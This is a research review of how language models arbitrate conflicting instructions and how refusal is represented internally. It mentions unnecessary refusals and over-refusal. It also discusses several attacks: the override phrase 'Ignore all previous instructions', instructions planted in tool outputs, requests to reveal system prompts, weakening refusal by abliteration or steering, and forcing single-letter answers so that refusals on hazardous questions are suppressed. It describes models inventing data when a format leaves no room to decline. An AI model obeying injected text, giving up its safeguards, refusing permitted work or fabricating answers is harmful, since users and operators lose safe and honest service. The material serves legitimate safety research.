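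Prompt wording affected models differently. When the user wrote "Ignore all previous instructions", the two Llama models followed the system prompt at most 2% of the time, while the three models with clearly positive authority effects showed no such collapse. A system prompt that claimed "absolute priority" raised obedience by 27 points in gpt-oss-20b but barely changed it in Llama-3.1-8B. As in *Control Illusion*, mentioning the conflict was a poor predictor of resolving it. Gemma-3-27B mentioned the conflict in 34% of its responses, compared with 4% for Gemma-4-31B.

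### Reading the outcome from activations

When a user's request conflicts with a system rule, Llama-3.1-8B usually follows the request. Balp-Straffon and colleagues conclude that the model's activations at the end of the prompt still indicate which of the two it will follow.

Their probe reached 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a classifier given only surface features, but that baseline may be too low. The classifier received the type of conflict and the arrangement (which constraint was in the system prompt) as separate inputs and could only add up their effects. It could not learn that a model prefers prose to JSON wherever they appear, because learning this requires combining the type with the arrangement. Activations contain both facts together, so some of the 17-point gap could reflect the model's preferences for particular constraints instead of a decision about which instruction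 ranks higher.

Results from two other models strengthen this doubt. In Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, probes also worked well at the end of the system prompt, before the model had processed the user's message. No conflict exists at that point, so these probes must rely on the system rule and its wording. The headline accuracies for these models, 95% and 93%, came from positions in the response itself, and Qwen's came from the last position, after the model had written its answer.

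Probes trained to predict which side would win on one category of constraint mostly failed on others, though they should have worked if a single signal recorded the outcome. Their accuracy on other categories averaged 50% in Qwen, the same as guessing, and 56% in gpt-oss, compared with 68% and 65% within a category. This resembles the constraint-specific signals that probes found when there was no conflict.

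### Steering four conflicts at once

The steering experiment gives more support to a shared arbitration component, a part of the model that settles conflicts whatever they are about. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used four conflicts in Llama-3.1-8B: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". They found one direction for each. Without steering, the model followed the system prompt in 13% of its coherent responses. Adding any one of the four directions left that figure between 11% and 26%. Adding their average at the same strength raised it to 40%, and adding the average at a somewhat higher strength raised it to 53%.

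A shared component would explain this. Suppose the direction for each conflict *c* is the sum of a shared part *s* and a part of its own *u_c*:

*v_c = s + u_c*

average = *s* + (*u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄*) ÷ 4

If the four separate parts are equally long and at right angles to one another, their average is half as long as any one of them, while *s* keeps its full length. The average of the four directions therefore points more towards *s*, the part the conflicts share, than any one of them does. If *s* settles conflicts, this average should steer the model better than any single direction, and it did.

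Four separate mechanisms could produce much the same result. Each reported figure covers all four conflicts together, so a direction that fully controlled its own conflict but none of the others would raise the overall figure only to about 35%. The averaged direction acts on all four conflicts, though less strongly on each, and could beat every single direction even if the four mechanisms shared nothing. The list direction's 25% fits this explanation. The JSON direction's 11% fits less well, because it produced no overall gain even though its own conflict was among those tested. A better experiment, which the study does not report, would average three directions and test the result on the fourth conflict.

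The results also varied by conflict. For lists and opening words, the average direction moved the model towards following the system prompt whichever constraint it contained, as a component that responds to rank should. For JSON and tense, it worked only when the system prompt required plain English or the present tense, not when it required JSON or the past tense. In those two conflicts, the direction may just push the model towards plain, present-tense prose. The automatic check also counted the future tense as present, so it passed one steered answer that began "You will not be able to find any practical ways to save money".

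The steering results make a partly shared component plausible in Llama-3.1-8B but are far from establishing one. They cover four conflicts about form in a single model, and the failed transfer between categories in Qwen and gpt-oss is evidence against a shared component. Balp-Straffon and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to other models or to conflicts about meaning or safety.

### When the prompt describes rank in words

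Rank can also come from the text itself, as when a prompt says that the CEO wants one thing and an intern another. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, report that Llama-3.1-8B followed the CEO's constraint in 42% of simple prompts, a claimed expert's in 48% and a claimed majority's in 44%, but followed the system prompt only 7% of the time. A single component for obeying rank should treat these cases alike.

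Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, looked for such a component in Llama-3.1-8B, using 120,000 prompts that covered both system-user and social conflicts. Probes could predict from the activations which constraint the model would follow. The directions for the three social conflicts (CEO, expert and majority) were similar to one another, but the direction for system-user conflicts was nearly unrelated to them. Zeng concludes that the model represents the two kinds of conflict in distinct subspaces.

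Low similarity between two probe directions is weaker evidence than it seems. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained three types of probe on the same conflicts and got directions that were also nearly unrelated, with average similarities between 0.02 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 means identical. Zeng used one type of probe throughout, so the resemblance among the social conflicts is still informative. But those prompts also all put both constraints in the user's message, and this shared layout may partly explain the resemblance.

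Zeng also estimated how much the text of each constraint contributed to the first word of the response. In 26% of system-user conflicts, one constraint made the chosen word more likely and the other made it less likely, compared with 16% of majority-minority conflicts. Yet the system constraint contributed at least as much as the user's in only 7% of system-user conflicts, while the majority's constraint contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71% of majority-minority conflicts. Zeng treats the opposing effects as the model detecting a conflict, but this doesn't establish detection, since two passages can affect a word's probability in opposite directions without the model representing that they contradict each other.

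Zeng then tried to make the model treat system rules more like majority opinion, using a steering vector equal to the average activation on majority-minority prompts minus the average on system-user prompts. The steering didn't make the model favour the system prompt. Under strong steering, the model used the word "like" 20 times when the system prompt demanded at least ten uses and the user asked for fewer than two. When the two instructions were swapped, it used the word 339 times. Zeng interprets such cases as a boost to instruction-following, whoever gives the instruction.

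A direction like that would be the best evidence so far for a single compliance mechanism, but these examples don't establish that one exists. The response with 339 repetitions was gibberish, and it broke the system's rule as thoroughly as it met the user's request. When the system and user set opposing word limits, stronger steering shortened the answer regardless of which one asked for brevity. A random vector of the same magnitude also shortened answers in one of the two arrangements. The steering vector may mostly be disrupting the model's output in ways that happen to satisfy some instructions.

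### Turning the two instructions up and down

Zeng, Lee and colleagues later intervened on attention, the process by which a model draws on earlier text as it writes. Each attention head gives every earlier position *t* a weight *αₜ* and adds up vectors of information from those positions:

head output = *α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₜvₜ*

Because this is a sum, the team could calculate how much the system's text and the user's text each contributed to the model's first word through each head. In one typical failure, the model began to answer in French, and its attention was concentrated on the user's conflicting instruction, especially in the later layers.

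Their method, V-Steer, picks out the heads in which the user's text contributes more than the system's. It multiplies the *v* vectors in those heads by 3.5 for the system rule and by 0.25 for the conflicting request. On the *Control Illusion* prompts, this raised obedience to the system from 7% to 84% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 10% to 74% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 14% to 83% in Llama-3.1-70B. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt never raised it above 32% in these models. With that sentence added, the user's text still contributed more than the system's in almost the same heads.

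V-Steer also changed whom a single model obeyed with little effect on its ability to meet format constraints. A simpler version, which turns up the whole system message and turns down the whole user message, raised Llama-3.1-8B's obedience to the system from 7% to 83%. The same settings lowered its IFEval score by only about two points, from 82.4 to 80.1. Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, fell more, by 8.5 points, probably because the question itself is in the user's message. A gentler setting lowered MMLU by only two points and still raised obedience to 61%.

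Zeng and colleagues have not shown that these heads judge rank, because in V-Steer the experimenter marks which text should win. The method works just as well in reverse. When the team turned down the CEO's demand and turned up the intern's, the share of responses following the CEO fell from 42% to 15%. Changing every head also worked about as well as changing the selected ones, although it produced more repetitive text. The results suggest that the relative influence of the two passages largely determines which one Llama follows, and that Llama gives the system prompt little extra weight. They don't show how a model that does respect rank weights the passages correctly.

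### Whether obeying rank is itself one ability

Even models that usually follow the hierarchy do so more reliably for some instructions than others, depending on what the higher-ranking instruction requires. *IH-Benchmark*, which covers this in the most detail, concludes that robustness to conflicting instructions is "not a single uniform capability but a collection of behaviors". In its system-user conflicts, models obeyed a ban on one tool 90% of the time but a ban on all tools only 53% of the time. When the conflicting instruction came from a tool's output, they protected private information in 80% of cases but kept to the required format or language in only 50%. Without any conflict, they passed at least 96% of the checks on average.

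Reversals between models are stronger evidence of separate capabilities than averages like these, which could just mean that some rules are harder to uphold. GLM 5 resisted 92% of the planted instructions to take an unauthorised action, such as making a purchase, but only 57% of those to distort or omit information. Grok 4.20, with reasoning on, resisted 46% of the first kind and 76% of the second. This double dissociation lies within one part of the hierarchy, where the user outranks the tool. Safety training aimed at particular actions may explain some of it, an overlap the study could not rule out.

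Two models can also fail about equally often for different reasons. With no warning that tool outputs might contain attacks, Grok 4.20 resisted 31% of planted instructions and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite resisted 32%. When the system prompt included a detailed warning, Grok resisted 89% and Nova 35%. Grok could apply the ranking once the prompt spelled it out, but the explanation barely helped Nova.

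## Inside the model: refusal as one direction or several

The evidence for a single mechanism is stronger for refusal than for the other three kinds of compliance. One team found a single direction in activation space that controls refusal in many models. Later studies found many such directions, which vary with the reason for refusing. These findings are compatible because steering tests whether a direction changes the model's behavior, while similarity measurements test how closely the directions align.

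### The refusal direction

To find a refusal direction, researchers run two sets of prompts through a model: some that it refuses and some that it answers. They record the activations at the same layer and position, usually just before the reply begins, and subtract one average from the other:

*r* = average of *h* over refused prompts − average of *h* over answered prompts

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that each of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, has a single direction that mediates refusal. Suppressing this direction makes a model refuse harmful requests less often, and strengthening it makes the model refuse harmless ones too.

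This goes well beyond anything found for format compliance, where Stolfo and colleagues needed a separate vector for most constraints. But the refused prompts were harmful and the answered ones harmless, so the difference between their averages may include the model's recognition of harm as well as its decision to decline. It may also have little to do with refusals for other reasons.

### Recognising harm and declining

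In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate recognising harm from refusing by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They compared activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the user's instruction with those at the end of the whole prompt, after the chat template's closing marks. When a model answered a harmful request, the activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but those for other answered requests at the end of the prompt.

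The team then built a harmfulness direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one. In Llama 2 the two were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding either one could make the model refuse a harmless request, so the team used another test to distinguish their effects. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked whether this could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as an answer. The model normally answered "No", and it still did when they added the refusal direction, but adding the harmfulness direction changed its answer to "Certainly".

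The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of the request. The unchanged "No" is less informative, because the refusal direction may just make negative words more likely. When the request was to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction also produced "No", which was the wrong answer. A reader of the team's online summary similarly questioned whether answering "No" counts as refusing. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work shallowly, by directly producing words of refusal.

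A harmfulness direction can also pick up a trivial difference between prompts. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) built a direction in the same way for models from 75 training runs and reported that in 71 of them, the token that ended the instruction explained the readings. For example, if harmful prompts tend to end in a full stop and harmless ones in a question mark, the direction may mostly detect punctuation. Punctuation would not easily explain the cake result, but the possibility of such confounds is a reason to trust the steering more than the clusters.

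### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse safe requests because they lack the tools, information or physical body the request calls for. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six categories concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern the model's limits: tasks it cannot do, and requests that treat it as a person. Two more cover incomplete requests and questions with no determinable answer. The last is over-refusal of requests that only sound dangerous.

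For each category, the team computed a direction from 32 prompts that called for refusal and 32 benign ones. When they repeated this with different prompts from the same category, the directions were nearly identical, with average similarities between 0.97 and 0.99. Directions from different categories were much less alike, typically between 0.4 and 0.6. These are some of the pairs in Gemma:

| Two categories of refusal | Cosine similarity |
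|---|---|
| Help with crimes; hate speech | 0.92 |
| Tasks the model cannot do; questions with no determinable answer | 0.80 |
| Help with crimes; tasks the model cannot do | 0.48 |
| General safety; requests that treat the model as a person | 0.23 |
| General safety; incomplete requests | 0.13 |
| Over-refusal; incomplete requests | −0.06 |

The directions fall into two groups, one for safety and content policy and one for requests the model cannot fulfil. Gemma's activations have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large almost always have a similarity within 0.05 of zero. The typical similarity of 0.5 between the refusal directions is therefore far too high to be chance, though the categories would need a much higher similarity to share one direction.

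Still, a similarity of 0.5 does not establish that two kinds of refusal share anything, since the directions may be alike only because they start from the same place. For ten of the 11 categories, Joad and colleagues subtracted averages drawn from the same pool of benign prompts. If the benign average and the averages for two categories are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The lines from the benign corner to the other two then meet at 60 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.5.

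The source of the prompts seems to matter too. All four categories of requests that the model cannot fulfil come from a dataset called CoCoNot. A safety direction built from CoCoNot prompts has similarities of 0.55 to 0.72 with the directions for these categories, while one built from another dataset, WildGuardMix, has similarities of only 0.13 to 0.31. The benign prompts came from WildGuardMix, so each CoCoNot direction may partly represent whatever distinguishes CoCoNot prompts from WildGuardMix prompts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points to a similar problem in Qwen3-1.7B, where it finds that the plain difference between averages captured the topics of the prompts, whereas a trained probe picked out the hedging words that open a refusal.

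Joad and colleagues checked whether topics explained their results. Every category covered many subjects, and politics and law appeared in all 11. They also rewrote prompts to call for a different kind of refusal on the same subject, then rebuilt the directions. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited those limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Of the other five rewrites, two had no such effect and three changed only four to seven responses. The directions seem to represent the reason for refusing, though probably mixed with other things.

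### What happens when the directions are strengthened

Despite these differences, all 11 directions had much the same effect on whether a model refused. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma strongly along any of them, it refused almost every prompt, harmful or harmless. They describe this shared effect as a single control knob for refusal.

Strong steering is a poor test of whether the directions differ, because differences can't show once the model refuses everything. At one moderate strength, the share of harmless prompts that Gemma refused ranged from 38% to 82%, depending on the direction, and the safety directions generally raised it faster as steering increased. The directions were more alike in how refusal of harmful prompts compared with refusal of harmless ones. When six of the directions were each steered to the point where Gemma refused about two-thirds of harmless prompts, it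 refused between 95% and 100% of harmful ones. This is only moderate evidence that the directions are alike, because Gemma already refused between 89% and 97% of harmful prompts under the weakest steering.

The wording of the refusals differed much more. The team steered a model along each direction and asked how to steal money from an old lady. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, it replied that it was an AI and not capable of stealing. With the direction for incomplete requests, it said that it did not understand. In Gemma, all refusals from the treated-as-a-person direction cited the model's limits, while all those from the professional-advice direction cited safety or ethics. Llama's refusals were more mixed, and safety was the most common reason even for some non-safety directions.

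Suppressing a refusal direction has less uniform effects than strengthening one. When Joad and colleagues suppressed a direction derived from safety prompts, Gemma still refused 34% to 45% of the prompts in the four categories of requests that it cannot fulfil, compared with at most 15% in any safety category. Before the suppression, it had refused all of these prompts. More than half of the non-safety refusals therefore depended on something in the safety direction, and the rest occurred without it.

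The 11 category directions were much less important to Gemma's refusals than the steering results suggest. Adding any one of them could make the model refuse nearly everything, but removing any one changed at most 14% of its refusals in a mixed test.

### Two directions and one boundary

A small invented example shows how distinct directions can act as the same control. Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, *x* and *y*, and it refuses whenever

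refusal score = 0.87*x* + 0.5*y*

is above 1.5. Let *a* = (1, 0) be the direction for harmful requests and *b* = (0.5, 0.87) the direction for requests with missing information. Both have a length of about one, so their cosine similarity is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.87 = 0.5. Suppose also that a later part of the model chooses the wording of a refusal from

reason score = −0.5*x* + 0.87*y*

with negative values leading to "that would be dangerous" and positive ones to "I need more information".

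| | Activation | Refusal score | Reason score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request, no steering | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Two steps along *a* | (2, 0) | 1.74 | −1 |
| Two steps along *b* | (1, 1.74) | 1.74 | +1 |

Steering along either *a* or *b* takes the model across the refusal boundary in the same number of steps, because both directions approach the boundary at the same angle. An experimenter who counted only refusals would find the two directions interchangeable, even if separate parts of the network detected harm and missing information. Having the same effect on refusal therefore does not prove that the two directions share a mechanism.

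The same model can also show why some refusals survive suppression. A clearly harmful request at (4, 0) has a refusal score of 3.48. Removing its component along *b* moves it to (3, −1.74), where the score is 1.74, so the model still refuses. The same change moves a borderline request from (2, 0) to (1.5, −0.87), where the score is 0.87, so the model answers it. Overlap between two directions can therefore leave some refusals in place even without a backup mechanism.

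### Cones and independent directions

In the example, any direction that points towards the boundary will produce refusals if the push is strong enough, so a single boundary comes with a whole range of refusal directions. Real models have such ranges too. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation to search for them in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, instead of subtracting averages. They looked for sets of directions at right angles to one another, *b₁* to *bₙ*, such that every combination

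*r* = *λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ*, with no *λ* below zero

controls refusal. Such a set of combinations is called a cone. With two basis directions, it is the quarter of a plane that lies between them.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. Control of refusal became less reliable as the cones gained dimensions, particularly in small models, where more of the directions inside the cone had little effect. The researchers suggest that larger models have room for more refusal directions because their activation vectors have more entries. The cones rule out the idea that only one direction can control refusal, but they do not show that refusal has several mechanisms, because a single boundary is enough to produce a cone.

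Two refusal directions at right angles are not necessarily separate mechanisms either. If *a* and *b* are at right angles, removing *b* from a layer's activations leaves the component along *a* unchanged in that layer. But later layers compute new activations from what remains, so the component along *a* can change there. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the usual one, and removing either weakened the other in later layers.

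They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if, at every layer considered,

cos(*h*, *a*) is the same before and after removing *b*, and
cos(*h*, *b*) is the same before and after removing *a*

where *h* is the model's activation at that layer. This counts the indirect effects that a right angle misses. The search penalised departures from the condition, so the directions it found meet it only approximately, but they barely affected each other.

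There were several independent directions, each generally with a weaker effect on refusal than the one before it. In Gemma 2 2B, intervening on several of them together had a larger effect than intervening on one. Combining ordinary refusal directions from different layers did not increase the effect in this way, which suggests that the independent directions each contribute something different.

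This is the study's best evidence for more than one mechanism, with two reservations. First, the team optimised all the directions to produce the same target responses, which it had generated with the ordinary refusal direction. The search could therefore look for new ways to produce one behaviour, but not for different reasons to refuse. Second, independent directions may still contribute to a single decision, because the independence condition covers only how strongly each direction is present in the activations, not whether a later component adds them together.

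### Shared and specific features

Two directions with a similarity of 0.5 might be different mixtures of the same ingredients. If each combines one shared ingredient with one of its own, in equal amounts and all at right angles, their cosine is exactly 0.5. To look for such ingredients, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector as

*h* ≈ *z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ*

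Each *d* is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each *z* is the strength of that feature for a given text. One half of the autoencoder computes the strengths from *h*, and the other half adds the features together at those strengths. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild *h* accurately while leaving almost all the strengths at zero. People can often tell what a feature responds to, such as requests to transcribe audio. The dictionaries for Gemma had 16,384 features.

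For each feature, Joad and colleagues calculated how much more often it was active on prompts the model refused than on benign prompts it answered. For each of the 11 categories, they listed the 1,000 features with the largest differences. They report that 878 to 893 features, depending on the layer, were in all 11 lists, which is about 5% of the dictionary and nearly nine-tenths of each list. They call these features a reusable core, supplemented by a tail of more specialised features.

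Those counts cannot be quite right. The paper also gives the overlap between each pair of lists, and the smallest overlaps are 787, 767 and 731 features at the three layers. Any feature in all 11 lists is also in the overlap of every pair, so the core at each layer can be no larger than the smallest overlap there.

Even the corrected numbers may overstate how much is shared. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, note that a Gemma dictionary of this kind has only about 91 features active at once. A list of 1,000 could therefore include, after the features that distinguish refusals, many that are almost never active for any category. If the ranking always breaks ties among these in the same order, the same irrelevant features will fill the end of every list. This would explain why over-refusal and incomplete requests share at least 798 features at each layer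 even though their directions are nearly perpendicular.

Much shorter lists of features give better evidence for a shared control over refusal. Joad and colleagues averaged the top ten features for each category and used the averages for steering. Stronger steering raised refusal of harmful and harmless prompts together, much as it had with the original directions. Randomly chosen features had far weaker effects.

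Some features also seem to respond to several reasons for refusing. GPT-4 labelled each feature from the 20 prompts that activated it most. One feature's label was about missing material when the prompts came from the combined data, malware and revealing private information when they came from the crime prompts, and transcribing attached media when they came from the unsupported requests. The feature may represent something general, such as a request that the model should not simply carry out, or the labels may differ only because GPT-4 was given different prompts each time. Other features were more clearly specialised, such as those for drawing portraits and picking stocks.

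### From reasons to wording

If all refusals pass through a shared decision, different kinds of refusal should look alike at some point in the network, even if the model detects and explains them separately. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, looked for such a point using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. A set might include a request for an invented person's phone number, which the model cannot know, and a request for a real person's number, which it should not reveal. Each is matched with its own harmless, answerable prompt. The two refusal directions therefore have separate baselines, unlike most of the directions in Joad and colleagues' comparison.

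In six models, Son and colleagues found similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 between the direction for refusing because of missing knowledge and the direction for refusing because an answer isn't allowed. These figures are higher than most of the comparable ones in Joad and colleagues' data, perhaps because the prompts matched so closely, and partly because Son and colleagues reported the layer where the similarity was greatest. This layer was usually in the first half of the network. In the last few layers, a component specific to each type of refusal became prominent. The shared direction favoured words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two directions separated legal and privacy terms from words about what information is available. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds.

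A probe trained to recognise safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more on the shared component. A simpler explanation is that the knowledge prompts often contain invented names, which a probe can learn to spot without learning anything about refusal. In four of the six models, the safety probe was slightly more accurate on knowledge prompts than on the safety prompts it was trained for, which suggests that the knowledge prompts were easier to classify.

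Khindkar and Povarova found clearer separation when they compared harmful requests with requests for the model to reveal its system prompt. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for the two kinds of request had a similarity of 0.25. Suppressing the features associated with harmful content lowered refusal of harmful prompts from 100% to 55%, while refusal of system-prompt requests stayed at 100%. Suppressing the features associated with system-prompt requests lowered refusal of those requests to 35% and refusal of harmful prompts to 95%.

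This is a double dissociation within refusal, though it is based on 10 to 20 prompts per category. The result also depends heavily on what counts as refusing, because many of the "lost" refusals about the system prompt had become polite deflections, and the model disclosed little more than before.

In another experiment, Khindkar and Povarova added the harmful-content direction while the model was refusing to discuss its system prompt. The model still refused, but its use of words about danger and illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the rate was about 1 to 2. On ordinary questions, strengthening the harmful-content features sometimes produced unnecessary refusals in the same style. For example, the response to a question about how to learn Spanish included the warning "Learning a language is a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor."

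Khindkar and Povarova considered whether two separate circuits produce these refusals or two detectors feed one shared circuit. They prefer separate circuits because the two sets of features had their effects at different depths, but two detectors could also work at different depths. At the latest layer tested, suppressing the harmful-content features also weakened refusals about the system prompt, as would happen if both kinds of refusal shared a final stage. A three-stage process, in which several detectors feed a largely shared decision and the model then chooses its wording, would fit most of the results on refusal, including the separation of harm from refusal that Zhao and colleagues describe. No experiment has yet traced all three stages in one model.

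Refusal can therefore look like one mechanism when researchers intervene on it and several when they examine its representations. It is also only one of the four kinds of compliance. Similarly, Balp-Straffon and colleagues used an averaged direction to make Llama-3.1-8B follow the system prompt more often in conflicts. Even if that direction worked on every kind of conflict, the model might still detect conflicts over JSON and conflicts over tense in separate ways.

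## How refusal interacts with other compliance

A strict answer format can stop a model from declining a request it would otherwise decline. The reverse effect is much smaller, since models with weakened refusal still meet format requirements about as well as before. Two separate processes that compete to determine the answer would explain this better than a single capability, although some results suggest that the two share some parts.

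### Whether a refusal obeys or disobeys

A refusal required by a system rule counts as instruction-following, even though the model disobeys the user. But most safety refusals aren't required by anything in the prompt, so they are a kind of obedience only if the model is applying a rule it learned in training.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When they held the reasoning fixed and regenerated only the answer, the outcome varied much less, which suggests that these models decide whether to refuse at least partly during the reasoning. One of the four, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, was trained to recall written safety policies and reason about them. In the paper's examples, its reasoning cites policy before it refuses.

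DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained to imitate a larger model, looks less like it is following rules. On requests that it sometimes refused and sometimes answered, the first sentence of its reasoning often determined whether it refused, and two openings with nearly the same meaning could lead to a refusal in one case and an answer in the other. A model checking requests against a policy should not be so sensitive to how its reasoning begins. But the team chose these requests because the outcome varied, so the model's behavior on them may not be typical of its refusals.

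Models seldom cite rules when they explain a refusal. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 70% of the non-compliant responses gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited a policy and 1% cited a lack of ability. These stated reasons are weak evidence about what causes a refusal, because a developer can train a model to obey a policy and to explain its refusals in ethical terms.

Counting refusals as format failures can make models that refuse more seem worse at following formats, even if the two are unrelated. *JudgeSense* (2026) describes 1,000 calls in which a Claude Sonnet model had to judge the relevance of medical documents. The model gave 583 usable verdicts, refused 249 times and produced 168 malformed answers. Treating every unusable reply as a format failure would give a failure rate of 41.7%. Among the 751 calls the model did not refuse, the rate was 22.4%.

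### When the answer must be a single letter

Developers often use multiple-choice tests as evidence about safety. One such test, WMDP, has 3,668 questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave these questions to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in two forms. The models either saw four options and had to reply with only a letter, or saw no options and answered freely.

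Llama refused in about 10% of its free responses and Qwen in about 1%. With the letter format, both models almost never refused, even on questions that Llama had refused in most of its ten free attempts. They also answered those questions correctly about as often as the ones they never refused. A WMDP score therefore measures what a model knows and is very poor evidence of whether it would refuse the same question in ordinary use. Epifantsev and colleagues also cite earlier work in which switching between multiple-choice and open questions changed scores on other safety tests by 5 to 20 percentage points.

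Refusals fall because of the instruction to reply with just a letter, not because of the options themselves. Nearly all of Llama's refusals began with the word "I", so the probability of that first word served as a measure of refusal. On questions that Llama usually refused, the probability was about 0.5 when the prompt contained only the question and its options. Adding the instruction reduced it to about 0.05. The instruction worked equally well in the system prompt and in the user's message. In these two models, neither of them from OpenAI, a user's request for a certain format can displace a refusal. That should not be possible if a refusal is obedience to a standing rule that outranks the user, as in OpenAI's Model Spec.

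A drop from 0.5 to 0.05 sounds as if something has switched refusal off, but it could happen without any change in the tendency to refuse. A model gives every possible next word a weight, and the probabilities depend on the total:

P(refusal) = refusal weight ÷ (refusal weight + letter weights + all other weights)

Suppose that, for the first word of the response, the refusal word has a weight of 5, all the other words together have 5, and the letters have almost none. The probability of refusal is 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5. If the format instruction gives the letters a weight of 90, the probability falls to 5 ÷ 100, or 0.05, even though the refusal word's weight is still 5.

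The refusal signal itself also seems to be weaker when Llama must answer with a letter. Epifantsev and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the refusal direction at layer 11 of 32. For questions that Llama usually refused, the similarity was 0.11 to 0.12 in the free form and about 0.035 in the letter form, compared with about 0.03 for benign prompts and 0.34 for plainly harmful ones. In the free form, the similarity was higher for questions that Llama refused more often, but this pattern disappeared in the letter form. One innocent explanation is that the model may treat the request as less harmful because picking a letter reveals less than writing an explanation.

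One experiment tested for competition directly by disabling the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters in Llama. The probability of refusal rose from about 0.007 to about 0.05, while disabling random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. This is real but modest evidence of competition. Llama still gave the correct letter a probability of about 0.65, down from 0.77, and anything that weakens the letters leaves more probability for other words. The heads are also in roughly the last quarter of the network, so they cannot explain why the refusal signal was already low at layer 11. In Qwen, disabling the corresponding heads did not bring refusal back, and the difference in activations was small and noisy.

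### When a form leaves no room to decline

A required format can also override a model's refusal to answer for lack of information. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed 13 models a social-media post with its numbers of likes and replies but none of the replies, and asked how people had reacted. The honest response is to decline to answer. The question stayed the same, but the required format was either prose or one of two versions of JSON. One version let the model report missing evidence in every field. The other required it to fill in a mood, several themes and a typical reaction.

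| % of responses that invented a reaction | Prose | JSON, may report missing evidence | JSON, all fields required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 shows most clearly how declining can compete with following a format. It declined almost every time in prose and every time the JSON had a place for a refusal, so it was willing to decline until the format left no room. A second task shows the same conflict within single responses. GPT-5.5 had to fill in support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. It invented the customer's mood in all 20 tickets, because that field accepted only a fixed list of moods. In the field for a customer quotation, which accepted any text, it wrote that no quotation was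 available.

Models sometimes break a required format in order to refuse. Haiku refused to fill in the required fields in all 40 trials, and Opus refused in 39 of 53. Both were able to use such a form, since they filled in every field correctly when a ticket included the transcript. Haiku invented reactions more often in prose than under the strictest format, the opposite of GPT-5.5's pattern. Whether a model follows the format or refuses must depend on how it was trained, and size doesn't predict it.

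The nine open models are less informative because most of them invented a reaction nearly every time they answered in prose, which left few refusals for the format to prevent.

Usman also added a system rule against guessing the mood. In an earlier version of the task, this rule had cut invention in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference in four of the six models, but Phi-4 went from always inventing a reaction to never inventing one. There were only ten trials per model. A required format can therefore override an operator's rule about content as well as a model's own tendency to decline. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a similar conflict between completing a task and satisfying a strict output format, and calls it "goal competition".

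### Side effects of weakened refusal

If refusal and format compliance depend on the same components, weakening refusal should also impair format compliance, even on harmless prompts such as those in IFEval. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested 42 versions of ten open models, all altered to weaken refusal, on IFEval and four other benchmarks. The original models refused about 80% of a set of harmful prompts, and the altered ones refused about 32%. The change in a model's average score across the five benchmarks ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9.

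None of the 42 versions lost more than eight points on IFEval. Another version, which Young made as a control, lost 10.4, but it also lost 53 points on a programming test, so the damage was not limited to following instructions. These results are good evidence against a large shared component, but an important caveat is that Young selected versions whose replies to harmless prompts began much like the original model's, which favours small side effects.

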